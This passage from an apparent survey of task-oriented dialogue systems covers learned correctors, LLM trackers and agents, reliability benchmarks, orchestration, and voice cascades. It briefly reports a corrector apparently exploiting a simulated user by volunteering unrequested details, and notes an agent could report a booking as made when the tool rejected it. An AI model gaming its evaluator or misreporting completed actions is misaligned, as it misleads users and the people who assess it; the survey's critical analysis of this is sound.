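| PPTOD, a single network | 61.0% | Not applicable | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with example dialogues in its prompt | 62.3% | Not applicable | 88.3% |

The universal model improved even the hand-built pipeline, which the 2022 networks had not improved. The D3ST row looks like another case of interface loss. D3ST, the tracker from *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*, predicts slots and values directly from the conversation. Its system scored 25 points lower than the hand-built one, which used the same policy and reply templates. The corrector reads the conversation, so it can put a missing answer back into the policy's output. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

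These gains required about 200,000 simulated turns of reinforcement learning for each system. The corrector also adapts to the typical behavior of the modules it was trained with. If the provider of GPT-4o mini changed the model, the corrector would have the same kind of mismatch between training and input as any other module whose input had changed.

### How much of the improvement reaches people

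Ohashi and Higashinaka tested both kinds of corrector with online workers, about 40 for each version of a system.

| System and correctors | Simulated success | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 pipeline, none | 43.3% | 39.0% |
| NLU only | 62.2% | 53.7% |
| Tracker only | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Policy only | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| All three | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| 2025 pipeline, none | 69.2% | 46.5% |
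| Earlier correctors | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| Universal model | 89.4% | 54.2% |

With groups this small, each human success rate could easily be 15 points too high or too low. In the 2022 trial, only the policy corrector produced a statistically significant improvement in task success. The tracker's corrector helped people much more than it had helped the simulated user, while the NLU's corrector helped them less. The researchers suspect the NLU's corrector had adapted too closely to the simulated user's phrasing.

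The universal model's gain of 20 points in simulation shrank to about eight with people, which a trial with groups of 43 and 48 people can't distinguish from chance. Its users were no more satisfied, rating it 2.56 out of 5 compared with 2.63 for the uncorrected system. One conversation suggests a reason. A worker asked for a good restaurant in the centre of town, and the NLU missed the location. The model correctly added it, but then also added a phone number to the policy's output, which the worker hadn't asked for. Ohashi and Higashinaka think the model had learned from the simulated user that volunteering details makes success more likely, but people may find the extra details tiresome.

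A simulator that scores better on automatic measures may not solve this. *DuetSim* (2024) built simulated users from pairs of language models. One version was among the best on automatic measures, but 20 human judges rated its conversations poorly. Human judgements are also an imperfect standard. In *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), people ranked different versions of a system in the expected order in only 41% to 44% of cases on MultiWOZ. The study's simulator, MetaSim, did so in 33% to 40%.

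The pipeline experiments all use MultiWOZ, so they cover only typed requests for tourist information in English, with no speech recogniser to introduce errors. Takanobu and colleagues expected their findings to hold for task-oriented systems generally, but most of the learned modules they tested predate large pretrained models, and the ranking changed within a year in the competitions. GPT-4o mini was the only large language model among the systems that Ohashi and Higashinaka corrected in 2025. Its 26-point gain was measured only in simulation, because the human trial used only the pipeline with the learned policy.

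## Large language models in place of the modules, 2023 to 2026

By early 2023, general-purpose language models could hold a conversation and follow written instructions, so a team could try one as a dialogue system without training it on any dialogues. The first attempts kept the pipeline's steps and prompted one model to perform each one. Later designs dropped steps, until some had no separate tracker or policy.

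### A prompted model that writes the state

Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, built a system that calls the model three times per turn. When the user asks for "Thai food, somewhere downtown", it works like this:

1. The first prompt asks which domain the user is talking about, and the model answers "restaurant".
2. The second prompt lists the restaurant slots, and the model writes only what has changed: `food: thai, area: centre`. A program adds this to the stored state, which already contains `price: cheap`, and queries the database.
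3. The third prompt contains the conversation, the state and the search results. The model writes a reply with placeholders for the restaurant's details.

Hudeček and Dušek asked the models only for changes to the dialogue state because the models didn't consistently list every slot. The system therefore carries old mistakes forward, like other trackers that edit their previous state.

They tested five models on recorded MultiWOZ dialogues. ChatGPT did best, with these results:

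| Prompt | Joint goal accuracy | Success with its own states | Success with correct states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 13% | 31% | 47% |
| Instructions and examples | 27% | 44% | 68% |

The best trained systems of the time reached about 60% accuracy and 82% success. Even with examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's success rate fell by 24 points when it relied on its own dialogue states, so using one model for every step did not stop errors from propagating.

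ChatGPT did better with live users than with recorded ones. Six annotators held 25 conversations with it and judged 76% of them successful, with about one clarification or correction per conversation. Recorded users can't correct the model, which probably explains part of the difference, but the annotators' backgrounds in linguistics and language processing may also have helped. More worryingly, all five models sometimes offered venues that weren't in the database.

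This design removes most of the labelling work that came with state growth. A developer can add a slot for outdoor seating by adding a line to the prompt. Module mismatch is also smaller, because nobody has tuned one step to another's mistakes. But the prompts still depend on the model, and Hudeček and Dušek had to change the state format and some instructions between models.

### The state as a function call

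Model providers soon began training their models to call functions, pieces of code that the model can request by name. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this ability to state tracking with a method called FnCTOD, which treats each domain as a function and each slot as one of its arguments. In our example, the model would write `find_restaurant(price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre)` and then a reply.

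The developer describes each function in the prompt, including its arguments and any fixed lists of values, much as developers did for schema-guided trackers a few years earlier. To save space, FnCTOD first gives the model only a short description of each function. Once the model picks one, the program adds that function's arguments to the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MultiWOZ without training it on that data set. Its joint goal accuracy averaged 62.6% when they scored the five domains separately, but was 38.7% when every slot in every domain had to be right. GPT-3.5 reached 38.6% by the stricter measure, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 37.7% after training on 7,200 dialogues from other data sets. With function calls, this level of accuracy no longer required a large model, but it was still low.

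The function call is also the database request, so nothing can be lost between the state and the query. A wrong argument is still as harmful as before. The function's description can rule out a food type that doesn't exist, but it can't rule out a valid type, such as Turkish, that is wrong for the request. Choosing the function first also adds a new source of error, because a model that picks the hotel function never receives the restaurant function's arguments.

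When a large language model replaces the modules, mismatches occur between the model and the functions it calls. If a programmer renames an argument, the model can use the new description without being retrained, but a vague description can cause errors. The descriptions grow in proportion to the number of slots, far more slowly than the number of possible states.

### An agent with instructions and tools

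In the third design, the developer writes instructions in ordinary language and gives the model a set of tools, such as restaurant search and table booking. The model decides at each turn whether to call a tool, ask a question or reply. AutoTOD, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early example. *The Behavior Gap* (2025) describes it as an agent that drops the traditional modules and relies entirely on a model that follows instructions.

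For the restaurant request, such an agent would search for cheap Thai food in the centre, read the record for The House and recommend it. If the user then asked for the phone number, the agent could answer from that record. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentTOD*, a successor to AutoTOD, that it is redundant to extract the user's goal and query a database on simple turns that need no outside information.

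An LLM agent always has the user's original words and keeps no separate state for a tracker to corrupt. It also avoids the limits of trackers whose output has no place for a question about a phone number. But the agent can still misread "Thai" as "Turkish" and search for the wrong food. The results then become part of the conversation, where they can mislead later steps. If the agent books a table, the mistake also enters the restaurant's records.

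An LLM agent has no confirmation threshold to retune after an NLU update, but its instructions may need retuning when the model changes. Developers adjust the instructions until a particular model behaves well, and a new model may respond differently to the same wording. Growth in the number of dialogue states becomes a testing problem. Ten optional rules about deposits, large groups and late cancellations may fit on one page, but they can apply in 1,024 combinations, and developers will not have tested all of them.

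*The Behavior Gap* compared agents of this kind with human experts on dialogue acts, tool choice and use of knowledge, and found measurable differences in complex tasks. The models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so its results are a poor guide to the size of the gap now.

### Training one model for many services

A team can also train a language model to carry out the explicit steps. In ESAinsTOD, Teng and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on 11 data sets containing about 472,000 turns. These data sets use different slot names and label different steps, so a model trained on all of them could easily confuse them.

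The training has an instruction-aware part and a schema-aware part. In the instruction-aware part, each conversation starts with numbered instructions that specify which steps to perform and in what format, such as identifying the domain, writing the state, choosing an action and replying. In the schema-aware part, a program inserts the domain's slots, values and intents into the text after the model has identified the domain. The program leaves out a schema that already appears in recent turns, which shortened the training text by 44%. The results of every step stay in the conversation for later turns.

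On MultiWOZ 2.1, ESAinsTOD had a success rate of 87.5%, compared with 84.6% for the same Llama model trained on MultiWOZ alone and 84.1% for the best earlier system in the comparison. The instructions and schemas mattered much more when the service was new. Teng and colleagues repeated the training on five data sets that did not include MultiWOZ, then tested the model on MultiWOZ twice, once with the correct results of all earlier steps in the conversation and once with the model's own results.

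| Training | State accuracy, correct history | State accuracy, own history | Success, correct history | Success, own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and schemas | 63.0% | 26.9% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Schemas only | 56.2% | 14.8% | 67.0% | 40.2% |
| Instructions only | 48.7% | 7.1% | 39.3% | 13.2% |
| Neither | 43.4% | 3.5% | 31.7% | 9.5% |

The fall from 63.0% to 26.9% suggests that early misunderstandings persist in language-model systems too. A tracker that had a 63% chance of handling each turn correctly, and never recovered from a mistake, would average about 23% over seven turns, only slightly worse than ESAinsTOD. Some of the fall probably has another cause. A correct history also shows the model which slot names and formats the new service uses, which would help most when the model has no schema.

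Success fell by about ten points, much less than state accuracy, so many of the lasting errors didn't prevent the system from offering a suitable venue and answering the user's questions. When the training included MultiWOZ, the harm almost disappeared. The success rate was 87.8% with correct earlier states and 87.5% with the model's own, compared with 85.8% and 84.7% for a version without schemas.

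Larger models did only slightly better, if at all. When Teng and colleagues trained an older method, UBAR, on three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, its success rate stayed between 77% and 79%. ESAinsTOD's rose slightly, from 85.3% to 86.7%. All of these models are very small by 2026 standards, so the comparison doesn't show how much a leading model would gain from the same training.

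### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Recorded dialogues are a poor test for agents because an agent may reach the right result through steps that differ from those in the recording. The τ-bench (tau-bench) family of benchmarks uses simulated customers instead. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task in the original τ-bench has a customer with an identity and preferences, a goal such as changing to an earlier flight, and a database of accounts and orders.

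In τ²-bench, the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through fixing a problem. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that in the airline and retail tasks, an agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer everything they need to know. *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that the next version, τ³-bench, adds banking and voice.

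These benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds on one try (pass@1) and how often it succeeds on all k tries at the same task (pass^k). *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier result on the original retail tasks, in which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one try but succeeded on all eight tries only 25% of the time.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose each attempts ten tasks and succeeds half the time. If the first always completes the same five tasks and always fails the other five, its pass^8 is 50%. If the second has an even chance on every task, its chance of completing any given task eight times in a row is 0.5⁸, so its pass^8 is about 0.4%. A developer can find out which requests the first agent can't handle and send them to a person. A successful test of the second agent does little to predict whether it will succeed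 with the next customer.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind, Thinkingbox-Bench, in which 18 models tried each of 507 tasks 20 times. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support. The travel tasks take an average of 8.8 actions and come with 3,684 words of company policy. Customers reveal some details only when the agent asks. A program then checks the database for wrong, missing or extra changes, and the task fails if any check fails.

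We can also estimate each model's average success rate on the tasks it did not complete every time. If p₁ is the success rate on one try and p₂₀ is the share of tasks completed on all 20 tries, this average is (p₁ − p₂₀)/(1 − p₂₀).

| Model | One try | All 20 tries | Average on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 36.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 48.3% |
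| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 45.8% |

Claude Opus 5 scored only about nine points higher than Kimi-K3 on one try, but it completed 2.7 times as many tasks when every try had to succeed. It is more like the first of our two invented agents, while Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the second. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only about one in nine on every try.

Many of the failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database. For instance, an agent might have used the right tool on the wrong booking. A log without error messages is therefore weak evidence that the customer got what they asked for, as a fluent reply was in the older pipelines.

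The simulated customers were cooperative, never changed their goals, and typed their messages, which ruled out speech recognition errors. Real callers would make the tasks harder in those respects, but they might also catch some mistakes that the simulated customers let pass.

### Leaving the business steps to code

Some builders respond to this inconsistency by using the model only to interpret the user. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Rasa, a company that makes dialogue software. A language model translates the conversation into commands in a small, purpose-built language, and ordinary code carries out the business logic. In our example, the commands might set the food to Thai and the area to the centre. The code would then run the search, ask for the number of guests and book only after the user had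 confirmed.

They report that building a chatbot this way took much less work than the usual method of training an NLU module to recognise a list of intents, and that the chatbot could handle complex dialogues that such modules could not. *AnyTOD* (2022) had divided the work similarly. It trained a model to work with policy programs it had never seen, so that a developer could change the program without retraining the model.

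The main argument for this division is that code does the same thing every time. If groups of eight or more must pay a deposit, the program can check the number of guests and stop the booking, whereas a written instruction only makes the right behaviour more likely. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, make the same complaint about prompts in online shopping, where a company may require a disclaimer or forbid certain promises.

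Their solution, GOPO, uses one model to choose a strategy and another to write a reply that follows it. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.948 on their measure of task completion in one shopping data set, compared with 0.934 for GPT-5.2. They call the chosen strategy a "hard constraint", but the training objective they give only penalises replies that differ from it in meaning. This penalty can't guarantee that a reply will include a disclaimer, for the same reason that a large negative reward couldn't guarantee that Williams's POMDP would check a password.

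Fixed code is also cheaper to run, because a program can check a deposit rule for almost nothing. An agent that took 8.8 actions per request and reread the 3,684-word travel policy before each one would process about 32,000 words of policy per request, although providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

Auditors benefit too, because they can read the rule and rerun it with the same input, whereas an agent may act differently when they repeat the request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends repeated runs, a complete record of each, and separate figures for rule compliance and for attempts at prohibited actions. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing, and not combining the figures into a single score, which could hide a serious weakness.

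### A language model inside a telephone system

Baidu Maps has replaced only some of the modules in the system it uses to telephone businesses and check details such as their location and opening hours. The original version, DuIVRS-1, was a pipeline with separate modules for understanding, dialogue management and generation. *DuIVRS-2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced these three with one language model of fewer than two billion parameters, but kept the old speech recogniser and synthesiser.

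DuIVRS-2 also keeps the dialogue flow of the old system, DuIVRS-1, as a finite state machine, a list of states with the permitted moves between them. At each turn, the program gives the model the conversation and the replies that the state machine allows. The model first reasons briefly about what the person meant, then picks a reply. In one call, a business owner who was asked whether the shop was open replied with a question. DuIVRS-1 treated the shop as closed and asked when it would reopen. DuIVRS-2 correctly inferred that it was open and went on to check the address.

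The researchers also used the state machine to prepare the training data. Most recorded calls were short and simple, so they sampled paths of different lengths evenly to include more of the unusual paths. They then improved the model in rounds, in which two larger models judged its answers, people settled disagreements, and the corrected examples went into the next round of training.

Human annotators judged single replies on three sets of test cases. The averages were:

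| System | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| DuIVRS-1, the modular pipeline | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% |
| New model, writing its own questions | 60.8% |
| New model, choosing a reply without reasoning | 39.0% |
| New model, reasoning and then choosing | 68.4% |
| Same, after the rounds of correction | 77.2% |

Replacing the modules with a language model therefore gained almost nothing by itself. The improvement came from the later rounds of correction, and a team might have improved the old modules with some of the same data. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what a current one could do with the same calls.

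In a two-month live trial, Zhang and colleagues divided calls at random among the two systems and human operators. DuIVRS-2 handled about 3,000 calls a day, although it can handle 400,000.

| | DuIVRS-1 | DuIVRS-2 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per question | 79.9% | 83.9% | 89.6% |
| Reaction time | 15 ms | 130 ms | 500 ms |
| Cost per call | Under ¥0.2 | Under ¥0.2 | ¥1.5 |

This is better evidence than a simulation because it comes from calls with real people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. But success here means obtaining one detail, not completing a call. If a call had three questions and the results were independent, DuIVRS-1 would get all three answers in about 51% of calls, DuIVRS-2 in 59% and a human operator in 72%.

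In a separate check of sampled replies, none of DuIVRS-2's replies fell outside the permitted list, compared with 2.08% when the model chose without reasoning. If one does in a live call, the program repeats the last valid reply. The list prevents invented questions, but the model can still choose the wrong permitted one.

### The case for letting the agent decide

Builders of agents can reply that fixed flows bring back work language models had removed. Somebody writing a flow has to anticipate that a customer may ask about parking halfway through a booking, or want to change the restaurant after giving the number of guests. An agent can handle both without a separate branch for each. It can also skip steps that a turn doesn't need, as *AgentTOD* proposes.

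A developer can also enforce some rules outside the agent. If the deposit rule is inside the booking tool, the tool rejects a group of eight without a deposit, whatever request the agent sends. This guarantees the same result as a scripted flow, although the agent, like SimpleTOD, could still produce a message saying the booking was made. For audits, a company can establish what happened from a record of every message, tool call and database change, even if the agent would act differently next time.

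General models can now follow a request well enough to act on it, so some of the older objections to agents no longer apply. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) favour a trained model that still writes a state and an action. They argue that prompted agents are sensitive to wording, vary between conversations and are less robust than systems trained for the task. They cite a 2023 study by Hudeček and Dušek, in which ChatGPT got the full state right on at most 27% of turns. Claude Opus 5 completes two thirds of much longer tasks on one try, while following thousands of words of policy.

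The objection about variation still holds, though far more for some models than others. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the business tasks in all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 did so for fewer than a fifth. A company could test its agent repeatedly, give it the requests it handles every time, and keep fixed code or human staff for the rest.

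## Pipelines rebuilt from language and speech models, 2024 to 2026

Although one language model could now do the work of several dialogue modules, developers kept connecting models in chains. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes such a chain as a graph whose nodes are modules and whose arrows carry one module's output to the next. Older dialogue pipelines also fit this description, but most of the modules are now language models.

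Systems that talk to customers commonly use two kinds of chain. In an orchestrated workflow, a program called an orchestrator steps through a flow chart and gives a language model new instructions at each box. In a voice cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply from the transcript, and a synthesiser speaks the reply.

### The whole flow chart in one prompt

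A developer can also skip the orchestrator and put the entire flow chart in the model's prompt. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two methods on travel booking and Zoom technical support, whose flow charts have 14 boxes each, and on insurance claims, whose flow chart has 55.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent in both versions. The orchestrated version used the popular LangGraph framework. At each box in the chart, the program inserted that box's instructions into the prompt, and where the chart branched, it called the model again to choose a branch. In the other version, the model received the whole chart and kept track of its place.

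Each version held 200 conversations per task with a simulated customer, also played by Claude. A Claude judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. A conversation counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success.

| Task | Version | Failures | Model calls | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Orchestrated | 24.0% | 10.8 | $0.077 |
| Travel | Single prompt | 11.5% | 8.7 | $0.103 |
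| Zoom support | Orchestrated | 9.0% | 9.4 | $0.054 |
| Zoom support | Single prompt | 0.5% | 6.9 | $0.076 |
| Insurance | Orchestrated | 17.0% | 17.3 | $0.174 |
| Insurance | Single prompt | 5.0% | 10.0 | $0.223 |

The single prompt makes fewer calls but costs more, because every call includes the whole chart. It scored higher on all five criteria in all three tasks. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score the same 1,200 conversations, because Claude might score its own unconstrained writing too highly. The single prompt still scored higher on task success, accuracy and consistency, but its advantage in naturalness almost disappeared.

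The step that chooses a branch is a new module whose mistakes propagate. If it classifies a stolen-car claim as a property claim, the agent asks the wrong questions and then checks the wrong coverage. An orchestrated insurance conversation had about 13 replies, which leaves roughly four calls for choosing branches. If each choice were right 95.5% of the time and no mistakes were repaired, about 17% of conversations would go wrong (1 − 0.955⁴), the same as the observed failure rate.

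### Training the flow chart into a small model

Paying a large model to reread a flow chart on every turn is wasteful if the chart rarely changes. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, trained the same three procedures into small models in May 2026:

1. A program picks a path through the flow chart and details for a customer, such as a destination and a budget.
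2. Claude writes a conversation that follows the path.
3. The researchers train a small model on thousands of these conversations, without showing it the chart.
4. In use, the model receives only a short prompt saying, for example, that it is a travel booking assistant.

This resembles SimpleTOD's training, except that a larger model writes the dialogues and nobody labels states or actions. The travel model had 3 billion parameters and the other two had 8 billion.

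| Task | Small trained model | LangGraph with Claude | Single prompt with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 5.5% failed | 24.0% | 11.5% |
| Zoom support | 11.0% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Insurance | 9.0% | 17.0% | 5.0% |

The two larger models reached 87% to 98% of the single prompt's scores. These percentages understate the gap, because failures in Zoom support rose from 1 to 22 in 200 conversations. In Zoom support, the small model was weakest on accuracy, probably because it knew less about the product.

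Dennis and colleagues estimate that the single prompt costs 128 to 462 times as much per conversation as the trained models. They assume a graphics processor rented for $2.50 an hour and kept busy with many conversations at once. A travel conversation with the single prompt costs a little over ten cents, so a company handling fewer than about 20 such conversations an hour would save nothing by renting the processor.

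When the procedure changes, the team must generate new conversations and retrain the model. This takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight processors, or three to four hours on one, including a test of 50 conversations. A test that small has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing a fault that affects 2% of conversations. Retraining may also change behaviour in parts of the procedure that nobody edited, as it did with NLU modules. The running system no longer contains a chart that an auditor can inspect.

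The scores warrant some caution because neither study gave its agents tools or a database. In one travel conversation, the small model recommended visiting Japan in "late May/early June" for the Gion Festival, which is held in July, but the judge gave the conversation 5 out of 5 for task success.

### Were the orchestrated systems good enough?

The travel experiment in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* gives one reason to doubt the LangGraph baseline. LangGraph failed in 24% of conversations when running Claude, while a different orchestrator failed in only 4.5% when running the same 3-billion-parameter model before training, which is far smaller than Claude.

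The failure count exaggerates this difference. LangGraph's average score for task success was higher (4.17 compared with 3.93), so its conversations tended to go either very well or badly. In the bad ones, it often ended the conversation early or looped between two boxes. A developer who saw that in a quarter of test conversations would probably fix the routing before release.

The examples Dennis and colleagues give are also weak evidence that orchestration caused the errors. In one, the LangGraph agent treats a €2,600 travel budget as the total for four people, and the simulated customer objects that it is per person. They say the orchestrator lost this information, but the customer had just called the budget "€2600 total for 4 people".

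In the Zoom example, the single-prompt agent suggests checking whether the browser has permission to use the microphone, which solves the problem. The LangGraph agent suggests the same check, but its simulated customer replies that the browser already has permission. The researchers still fault the agent for not finding that cause. Simulator errors like this should affect both versions, so they don't explain the overall gap, but they make individual failures hard to interpret.

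*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study by a company that sells customer-service agents, found the opposite. It tested agents on loans, online shopping and telecoms, with tools for jobs such as checking a customer's credit. Its orchestrator moves to the next step by applying fixed rules to the tool's result, such as "continue if the risk level is acceptable", and replaces the prompt and available tools at each step.

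The scoring is strict. A conversation gets zero if any tool call is missing, unnecessary or out of order, and otherwise the share of arguments that were right. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| Situation | Single prompt | Orchestrated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

Orchestration made a difference only when the agent had to stop. With a single prompt, the agent often continued after a failed check, but the orchestrated agent couldn't because it had no access to the later tools. A current model might stop without orchestration.

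The two results are compatible because the orchestrators do different jobs. The LangGraph orchestrator had a language model interpret the conversation at every branch, which added a source of error. The orchestrator in *Beyond IVR* applied code to structured results, so that step couldn't misinterpret what a customer said. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration may still help when agents use tools or when the model is weaker.

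### Why names are hard for voice cascades

Much of the research on state tracking used typed dialogues, which contain no speech recognition errors. In *Are Cascade Dialogue State Tracking Models Speaking Out of Turn*, Druart, Jacqmin and colleagues (2023) measured the difference these errors make, using a version of MultiWOZ with spoken user turns. Its test dialogues contain new place names, so a tracker can't rely on names memorised in training.

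The recogniser, Whisper, got about 8% of words wrong. The tracker's joint goal accuracy fell from 50.4% with correct text to 27.7% with Whisper's transcripts of human speech. The tracker could still identify which slots the user had filled almost as well, but it often gave them the wrong values. Precision fell by about 1% for slots with a fixed list of values, 10% for times, and 18% for slots with open-ended values, such as the names of hotels and stations.

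Open-ended trackers no longer needed a list of every possible name, but a tracker that copies names from a transcript also copies the recogniser's mistakes. This tracker sometimes corrected them, changing "huntington" to the English town of Huntingdon. It also added errors to a good transcript, changing "boney to boyd" to "boisey to boise".

Druart and colleagues tried three repairs, each added to the last. Standardizing the format of times and spellings raised accuracy to 32.0%. Replacing misheard names with similar ones from the system's own replies raised it to 33.4%, and training the tracker on transcripts of synthetic speech raised it to 34.7%. In a separate test, correcting only the transcripts of earlier turns added six points, so recognition errors in those turns were still lowering accuracy later in the conversation.

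A real system could also compare a doubtful name with the names in its database, which these experiments did not do. Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues (2025) report in *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* that approximate matching of their tracker's output greatly improved its handling of names. Their tracker is a speech encoder connected to a language model, with both trained for the task, so it isn't an ordinary cascade.

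Models trained to process speech and track dialogue state together still do worse on unfamiliar data. In *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on speech from one collection and text from MultiWOZ tracked 43.0% of dialogue states correctly on the first collection, but only 23.5% on spoken MultiWOZ.

### Cascades against single speech models

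A single speech model takes in audio and produces audio, so it can respond to tone of voice and doesn't have to wait for a transcript. In *X-Talk*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that a well-built cascade can also respond to tone and avoid a long wait. Their system transcribes while the user is still talking and starts to speak as soon as the language model has written a sentence. Separate models in the system describe the user's emotion and surroundings in text, which the language model receives along with the transcript.

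With the default components, X-Talk took 0.27 to 0.61 seconds to begin its reply, plus half a second to make sure the user had finished speaking. When the recogniser waited for the complete recording, the delay for a one-minute question was nearly four seconds. If the language model uses a tool, X-Talk fills the pause with a phrase such as "Let me check this for you". The tests show that a cascade can respond quickly, but they don't measure whether it completes tasks or compare it with a single speech model.

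*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, testing 12 systems on 213 customer-service scenarios, five times each, with a simulated caller that spoke aloud. A task counted as complete only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state. The table covers the seven cascades and three single speech models but omits the two hybrids.

| | Cascades | Single speech models |
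|---|---|---|
| Average task completion | 51% | 52% |
| Best task completion | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| Turn-taking score, out of 1 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Average loss in task completion with a French accent and café noise | 19 points | Under 5 points |

On clean audio, task completion depended much more on the choice of components than on the architecture, since the cascades' completion rates ranged from 34% to 74%. Single speech models timed their speech much better than the cascades did. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on turns that used a tool, far longer than X-Talk's delays in its own tests.

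The accent result is the stronger argument against cascades. A French accent alone reduced their task completion by ten points on average, while none of the single speech models lost significant accuracy. Errors in transcribing names and codes were again a likely cause. Across the seven cascades, accuracy on names and codes correlated with task completion at 0.93, although the systems with better recognisers may also have had better language models.

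That difference in language models also limits the main comparison. Bogavelli and colleagues compared complete products, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the transcript. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) had found that cascades were better than open speech models, including those of similar size, at calling tools and especially at filling in the arguments.

Single speech models also complete far fewer tasks than text agents. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. They completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with accents, noise and interruptions, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. The text agent is roughly a cascade with a perfect recogniser and no time limit, so much of the gap may come from the speech models having to answer quickly.

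Speech models have improved since then. In October, Riley (2026) reported that a new model, Grok Voice 3.0, scored higher than OpenAI's and Google's on an index of speech models. But in August, *DuplexWorld* (2026), a harder test, found that no system completed more than 67.4% of tasks on one try in any of its six simulated settings.

Cascades and speech-to-speech models are also merging. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) announces a product that ElevenLabs sells as one speech-to-speech model but built as a cascade. Other systems use a speech model for the conversation and pass tasks to a separate agent. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026) divides this arrangement into six editable modules, including one that decides whether to answer or delegate and another that interprets the request.

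When a speech model delegates requests, it adds another point at which information can be lost. *Duopra* (2026) found that success depends first on whether the speech model starts a request that accurately reflects what the user wants.

### Rewarding a step by the final result

When a call fails, a developer still has to find out which module to repair. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a voice cascade's language model separately, so that its mistakes aren't confused with the recogniser's. The test inputs include transcription errors and sentences split across messages. The benchmark can identify a weak model, but not which of several possible outputs would have led to a successful call.

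The Pipeline-Adapted Reward Model addresses that problem. Fan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PARM*, trained it in April 2026 on chains that solve mathematical planning problems, such as scheduling. One language model turns the problem into equations, and another turns the equations into a program. Neither model changes during training. Two reward models learn to choose among their outputs:

1. The first language model writes several sets of equations for each problem.
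2. The second writes several programs for each set.
3. A checker runs every program and compares its answer with the correct one.
4. A set of equations counts as good if at least one of its programs works. A program counts as good if it works itself.
5. Each reward model learns to score good outputs above bad ones.

For a set of equations F and its programs S₁ to S_N, the label is

R(F) = 1 if any of S₁, …, S_N gives the right answer, and 0 otherwise

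Equations that look elegant but lead to broken programs get a low score. When the system runs, each stage generates 32 candidates, and its reward model selects one.

On one set of 100 problems, the chain solved 39% without reward models, 44% with ordinary ones and 50% with the adapted ones. With a different reward model for the equations, it solved 49% both before and after adaptation. On a set of only 19 problems, it solved 16% with the ordinary pair and 11% with the first adapted pair. On school arithmetic, the adapted models raised accuracy from 92.7% to 96.3%, but the researchers didn't test ordinary reward models there. Choosing among candidates clearly helps, but the evidence for adapting the reward models is mixed.

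A dialogue team could use the same idea, like post-processing networks, with modules it rents and can't retrain, but the labels would need to change. Suppose a recogniser outputs "Thai" and "Turkish" as alternatives for the same word, and the team simulates ten continuations of the call from each. "Thai" leads to the right booking nine times and "Turkish" twice, because the caller sometimes notices the mistake and corrects it. Under the rule above, both readings count as good, so the reward model learns nothing from the pair. Labelling each reading with its success rate instead would give 0.9 and 0.2.

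These labels would also be much harder to collect for dialogue. For the arithmetic test, Fan and colleagues sampled ten plans per problem and ten programs per plan, or about 750,000 programs in all. Each program runs in moments, and its output can be checked against a single correct answer. In dialogue, each sample would be the rest of a conversation with a simulated user, and the reward model could learn patterns specific to that simulator. Generating 32 candidates at each stage might also take too long during a telephone call.

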